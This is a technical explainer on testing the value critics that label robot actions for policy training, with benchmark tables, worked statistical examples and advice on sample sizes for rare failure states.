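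Suppose a robot snags a sleeve when the value, on a scale from 0 to 100, is at 40 and has been rising by 2 points a second. Normal progress would give 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50 over the next five seconds. If the critic instead gives 41, 36, 34, 33 and 32, the deficits are 1, 8, 12, 15 and 18. The sensitivity is 18 and the slope is about 4 points a second. A critic whose value merely stalled at 40 would still have a sensitivity of 10, so a positive sensitivity does not show that the critic detected a loss of progress.

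A critic that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect result on three of the five measures. Its value would rise throughout every episode, so it would put the stages in the right order and never dip. Only its sensitivity and slope, both zero, would show that it ignores what the robot does.

### Do the measures predict success?

Xia and colleagues trained three versions of the critic. One saw only the current camera images, one also saw five past frames, and one saw 30. They then trained a policy on the labels from each critic.

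| | No history | 5 past frames | 30 past frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage ordering (higher is better) | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| Bump ratio (lower is better) | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Bump magnitude (lower is better) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Error sensitivity (higher is better) | 35.2 | 41.1 | 35.8 |
| Error slope (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Success, chip insertion | 28% | 46% | 30% |
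| Success, block disassembly | 44% | 60% | 42% |

The critic with five past frames did best on four measures, and its policy did best on both tasks. Xia and colleagues conclude that the measures can help engineers choose a critic before expensive training.

The evidence that these measures predict policy success is weak. With three critics, a measure unrelated to success would still pick the best one for a given task a third of the time. Of the other two critics, the one with 30 frames of history scored better than the one without history on four of the five measures, but their policies succeeded about equally often. Their stage-ordering scores differed by only half a percentage point, or one pair of stages in 200.

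Only error sensitivity shows a pattern similar to the success rates, with one critic well ahead and the other two close together. This fits the idea that a critic's reaction to mistakes matters more than its smoothness, but three critics are too few to establish it.

The gaps in success are also uncertain. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which fits 50 trials per setting, although Xia and colleagues do not state the number. With 50 trials, the 18-point gap between no history and five frames on the chip is about 1.9 standard errors, and the 16-point gap on the blocks is about 1.6. Success was higher with five frames in both cases, so short history probably does help.

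A firmer test would compare about ten critics. With that many, the critics' ranking on a measure would need a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the ranking of their policies for the agreement to be unlikely by chance. Each policy took 50,000 training steps on 32 processors, which may explain why the team compared only three.

### Accurate scores can still leave gaps

Even a good critic can produce a harmful set of labels. Xia and colleagues applied two labelling rules to the critic with five past frames. The strict rule looked 20 frames ahead and marked the top 30% of actions as high quality, while the soft rule looked 60 frames ahead and marked the top 50%. The strict rule worked better for inserting the chip, where about ten frames can decide success, while the soft rule worked better for the blocks, where useful movements take longer to show an effect.

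In tests with 10, 50 and 120 hours of training data, plain imitation improved little beyond 50 hours, while policies trained with labels kept improving. The reported gains over imitation, 26% on the chip and 34% on the blocks, seem to be percentage points.

The imitating policy made the fewest grasping errors because people rarely fail to grasp the parts, but it also copied their hesitation and repeated attempts at the slot, where it often failed. Strict labels reduced insertion errors but increased failures in the early stages. Xia and colleagues explain that strict selection can remove training examples of routine movements such as grasping.

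The likely mechanism is that a routine grasp raises the value at the normal rate, so it seldom ranks in the top 30%, and the policy trains on few grasps with a high-quality label. The robot nevertheless always runs the policy with that label. None of the five measures can detect this problem, because they evaluate the critic, not the labels.

Without training anything, engineers can check whether a stage of the task gets too few high-quality labels for its share of the frames by counting those labels in each stage. Suppose grasping makes up 25% of the frames but gets only 5% of the high-quality labels. A looser threshold for that stage would label more grasping frames as high-quality, but some of them would show clumsy grasps.

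### Three rounds of practice

For training on the robot, Xia and colleagues froze the policy and trained a small extra network that adds limited corrections to its movements, with a gate that learns when to apply them. In each round, the robot recorded 500 episodes with people ready to intervene. The team then updated the critic and trained the extra network on the segments that the critic marked as high quality and on older data that kept it close to the original policy.

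Success at inserting the chip rose from 46% to 86% over three rounds. In two continuous recordings, the finished systems inserted 30 of 35 chips and completed 58 of 70 block trials. With 35 chip trials, the true success rate could be between about 71% and 94%.

The team compared this with DAgger, treating every human correction as good. After one round the results were:

| Method | Critic | Labelling rule | Chip | Blocks |
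|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | none | all corrections count as good | 20% | 66% |
| Strict | 5 past frames | top 30%, 20 frames ahead | 56% | 70% |
| Soft | 5 past frames | top 50%, 60 frames ahead | 32% | 84% |
| Strict, no history | current frame only | top 30%, 20 frames ahead | 40% | 70% |

DAgger more than halved the success rate on the chip, to roughly the level of plain imitation. Xia and colleagues attribute this to poor movements in the corrections, and people typically needed two or three attempts to insert a chip. *ROVE* found a similar effect with a humanoid, which is further evidence against treating every human movement as good. On the blocks, though, DAgger came within four points of the strict method. If DAgger also retrained the whole policy, as its description suggests, part of the gap on the chip could come from the strict method's frozen policy rather than its filtering.

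The two versions that use the strict labelling rule differ by 16 points on the chip and not at all on the blocks. Xia and colleagues read this gap as proof that the critic's reliability directly affects practice. The labelling rule mattered at least as much. On the chip, the weaker critic with the strict rule beat the better critic with the soft rule, and measuring the critic alone could not have predicted this.

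### Playing a recording backwards

A critic that only tracks elapsed time passes most tests on successful episodes, so a useful test must separate progress from time. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this by playing a successful recording forwards and then backwards as one video, so that a shirt, for example, folds and then unfolds. A good critic's value rises in the first half and falls in the second.

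*RoboValue* is a benchmark of 35 two-armed tasks, 15 simulated and 20 real, with 2,792 test recordings. In the backwards test, a critic's score is the rank correlation between its values and the true order of progress, averaged over the forward and reversed halves and multiplied by 100. A perfect critic scores 100, and one whose values only track elapsed time scores 0.

TOPReward-32B scores a video by the probability a vision-language model assigns to the task being complete. It reached 93.6 on ordinary forward playback and 25.3 on the backwards test. If the forward half of that test scored the same as ordinary playback, the second half scored about −43, so the model's value tended to rise while the robot undid the work. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model instructed to remove credit for effects the robot had undone, scored 98.5 and 96.2.

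If a critic fails this test, RECAP-style labeling would give a robot that pulls a finished fold apart the same positive label as one that makes the fold.

Other tests hold the video fixed and change something else:

- With a different instruction, the same movements should earn less. Robo-Dopamine, a critic that compares images with a demonstration, often gave exactly the same gain when the instruction named another object or placement. This matters most for one critic that serves many tasks.
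- With the steps in a different valid order, each step should earn about the same. When a robot set out a tea set, Robo-Dopamine's newer version gave much more credit for placing the cups when that step came last. Labels from such a critic would favour one way of folding a shirt over another for no good reason.

### Mistakes and failed rescues

Liu and colleagues also recorded groups of episodes that start with the same mistake. In one episode the robot carries on without fixing it, in another it recovers, and in a third it tries to recover and fails. The critic's value should fall at the mistake. If the robot carries on, the value should not rise afterwards. If the robot tries to recover, the value should rise during the attempt, then keep rising if the attempt works and fall if it doesn't.

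A critic passes an episode only if it gets every trend right. A critic whose values rose and fell at random would pass about 25% of the episodes with an uncorrected mistake and 12.5% of each of the other two kinds, or about 17% overall.

| Model | Ranks a successful episode above a failed one | Value falls at the mistake | Value falls after a failed rescue | Episodes with all trends right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
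| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 66% | 48% | 33% |
| Flora | 90% | 62% | 42% | 27% |
| RoboMeter-4B | 81% | 51% | 45% | 25% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 73% | 72% | 65% | 34% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B | 86% | 74% | 49% | 39% |
| Random values | 50% | 50% | 50% | 17% |

The second and third columns come from the failed rescues. Robo-Dopamine was given one demonstration of each task, and the other models were given none. The models that best distinguished success from failure at the end of an episode were no better than chance at lowering the value after a failed rescue. They often gave credit for the attempt itself. A critic with this fault would give a positive label when a robot grabs at a falling shirt and misses.

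The benchmark also tests how accurately a critic locates the start of a mistake, using the start of the largest fall in the critic's value as its estimate. The best model without a demonstration was off by an average of 25% of the episode's length, or 15 seconds in a one-minute episode. RECAP's fine-tuning labels depend on changes over a single second, so with an error that large, the labels would usually mark the wrong movement as the mistake.

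These results cover models that had seen at most one demonstration of the task. Critics trained on hundreds of episodes of the same task might do better. Liu and colleagues provide 3,500 demonstrations for such training but do not yet report results for it. They also do not train policies on the scores, so the benchmark cannot show which of these faults harms the robot's performance most.

### Predicted and observed returns

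Engineers can test a critic most directly by setting aside some of their own recorded episodes before training, then comparing the critic's prediction at each step with the return that followed. A single return depends partly on luck, so the comparison should average over many similar states.

A critic can have a low average error and still be badly wrong in rare states. Suppose returns run from −1 to 0, and the critic's average error is 0.02 in common states and 0.25 in the rare states that make up 1% of the data. The overall error is then 0.022, almost the same as in common states alone. Engineers therefore need to measure error separately for states that occur more and less often. They could estimate how often a state occurs by counting the training episodes that contain a similar image, using the kind of image distance that DistAL computes.

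In the earlier example of a shirt slipping from the gripper, the robot's average return without help is −0.86, but a critic trained on many rescues predicts −0.58. Thirty unassisted attempts would measure the true average to within about 0.05, so the critic's error of 0.28 would be obvious. With only three attempts, the uncertainty would be 0.16, and the error could be mistaken for chance.

The set-aside episodes must show the robot acting alone. If they contain the same share of rescues as the training data, their average return is also about −0.58, and the critic would pass the test with a value that is wrong for the robot in use.

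#### Predicting the success of a whole policy

Engineers can check the predictions of methods such as *RoboFQE* with little extra work, because they have already measured the success rates of the fleet's past policies. They could train the critic on data recorded before the last update, predict the updated policy's success rate and compare the prediction with the measured rate. If the critic ranks five past policies correctly, engineers have some reason to trust its scores.

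This tests the average over whole episodes, but not whether the critic can choose between two movements in one state, which the labels require. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that a score can help to rank or filter episodes without having any absolute meaning, so success at ranking is no evidence that the score's values are right.

### Two movements from the same state

To test whether a critic can choose between movements, engineers need pairs of recordings that start from nearly the same state and continue differently. The critic passes if it usually scores the better movement higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the formula for label accuracy shows how quickly noise lowers a critic's accuracy towards that level. If the critic is right in 24 of 30 pairs, its true accuracy is probably between 63% and 90%.

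The testers must first establish which movement was better, and one outcome per movement is weak evidence. In the lucky catch example, the movement that succeeded was the worse choice. Setting up the same state again and repeating each movement gives better evidence but takes time. A team would need about 90 attempts of each movement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 50%. This test therefore suits movements whose success rates differ widely, such as a firm grip and a loose one.

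Engineers can also test an action-value critic on invented actions, without any recordings of the bad movement. Yang and colleagues found that ALOE's critic gave random shaking a low score, but shaking is easy to recognise as bad.

A graded test would be more informative. Starting from a grip that works, engineers could shift it by 2, 5, 10 and 20 mm and check whether the score falls as the grip gets worse. A critic that gives shaking a low score might still give a high score to a grip 10 mm off the cloth, and the graded test would catch that error. In *Beyond Imitation*, a critic overrated some jerky versions of normal movements, a kind of fault this test could also find.

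A state-value critic has no action input, so this test does not apply to it directly. Engineers can instead show it images of the scene one second after the bad movement, which requires someone to perform the movement once.

### Agreement with people

People can also judge single steps, and their judgements do not depend on how the episode ended. Liu and colleagues list Eval-Actions and RoboRewardBench among the benchmarks that compare a model's scores with human judgements. Testing a team's own critic this way takes little work if people grade only selected moments. A hundred ten-second clips of near-drops add up to about 17 minutes of video, which would take about 25 minutes to annotate at the faster rate that Cao and colleagues measured.

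The choice of statistic matters more than the amount of grading. Precision can be high just because mistakes are rare, as with the labels that Wang, Qiu and colleagues measured. Engineers should also report the share of mistakes that the critic labels positive, which is 100% for a critic that approves every frame.

Two people should grade the same sample separately. If they agree on only 80% of the steps, a critic that agrees with one of them 80% of the time may already be as good as the test can show. Graders also miss some mistakes. A grader who sees a portafilter at a slightly wrong angle may not foresee the trouble it will cause at the espresso machine, while a critic trained on hundreds of outcomes might predict it. When the critic and a grader disagree, engineers need to check what happened next before they count the disagreement as a critic error.

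### Asking the policy for bad actions

Engineers can run a policy trained with advantage labels from the same starting positions under the positive label and under the negative one, then compare the success rates. The weights and scenes are the same, so a clear gap shows that the labels carried information and that the policy learned to use it.

If the two runs succeed equally often, the critic's labels may be close to random, or the policy may ignore them, as Zhou and Levine found for many advantage-conditioned policies. Engineers can check the second explanation without a robot by feeding the policy the same recorded images with each label and measuring how much the movements it outputs differ.

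The test needs about 100 trials with each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 40%, and about 400 with each label if the rates are 55% and 45%. Running the robot with the negative label makes drops and collisions more likely, so it is best done in simulation or with soft objects.

This test comes after the policy has trained on the scores, but it can still come before deployment. It leaves out a comparison with a policy that imitates the same recordings without labels. If that policy does as well as the positive run, the critic added nothing. Liufu and colleagues ran this control on towel folding, and the policy with value inputs did clearly better than the one without them.

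### How many rare cases are enough

All of these tests miss errors in rare states if engineers report only an average. A critic that mislabels every state in a rare 1% of the data, and labels the rest correctly, is 99% accurate. The errors are even harder to see in a more realistic critic. If 75% of its labels are right in both common and rare states, and then all its labels in the rare states become wrong, its overall accuracy falls only to about 74%.

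Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that always returns a confident score can be unsafe even when its average error is low. They recommend including tests where the model should withhold a score, for example when something blocks the camera's view. The critics in RECAP and Robo-ValueRL cannot withhold a score.

Rare states therefore need a test of their own, and the number of cases limits what it can show. If a critic makes no errors in $n$ independent cases, the highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

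$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For larger $n$, this is close to $3/n$.

| Rare cases without an error | The true error rate may still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A critic with a 10% error rate would still get 30 scores in a row right 4% of the time, so a perfect result doesn't rule out that rate. If the critic gets one of the 30 wrong, its true error rate could be as high as 15%.

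The test cases must come from different episodes, because frames within an episode show almost the same scene. A near-drop that lasts two seconds gives 100 frames at 50 frames a second, so three episodes supply 300 frames. If the critic makes no errors on them, counting each frame as a case puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate just below 1%. The test has only three independent cases, so the limit should be 63%.

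Collecting thirty cases of a state that occurs once in 500 episodes would take about 15,000 ordinary episodes, but an operator could stage them in less than two afternoons. Staging thirty cases each of ten rare states, such as a snagged hem or a shirt hanging by one sleeve, would take about 15 afternoons. Pooling them into one test would not save any work, because each state would still need its own score. A critic could be wrong about every snagged hem and still be right in 90% of the 300 pooled cases.

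Staged states also differ slightly from real ones. A shirt that an operator has hung from the gripper is still, while one that has just slipped is swinging. If the critic takes past frames as input, as the best one in *Robo-ValueRL* does, those frames would also show the operator's hands. Engineers can reduce the difference by steering the robot into the bad state, as Liufu and colleagues did, and by including the few natural cases they have.
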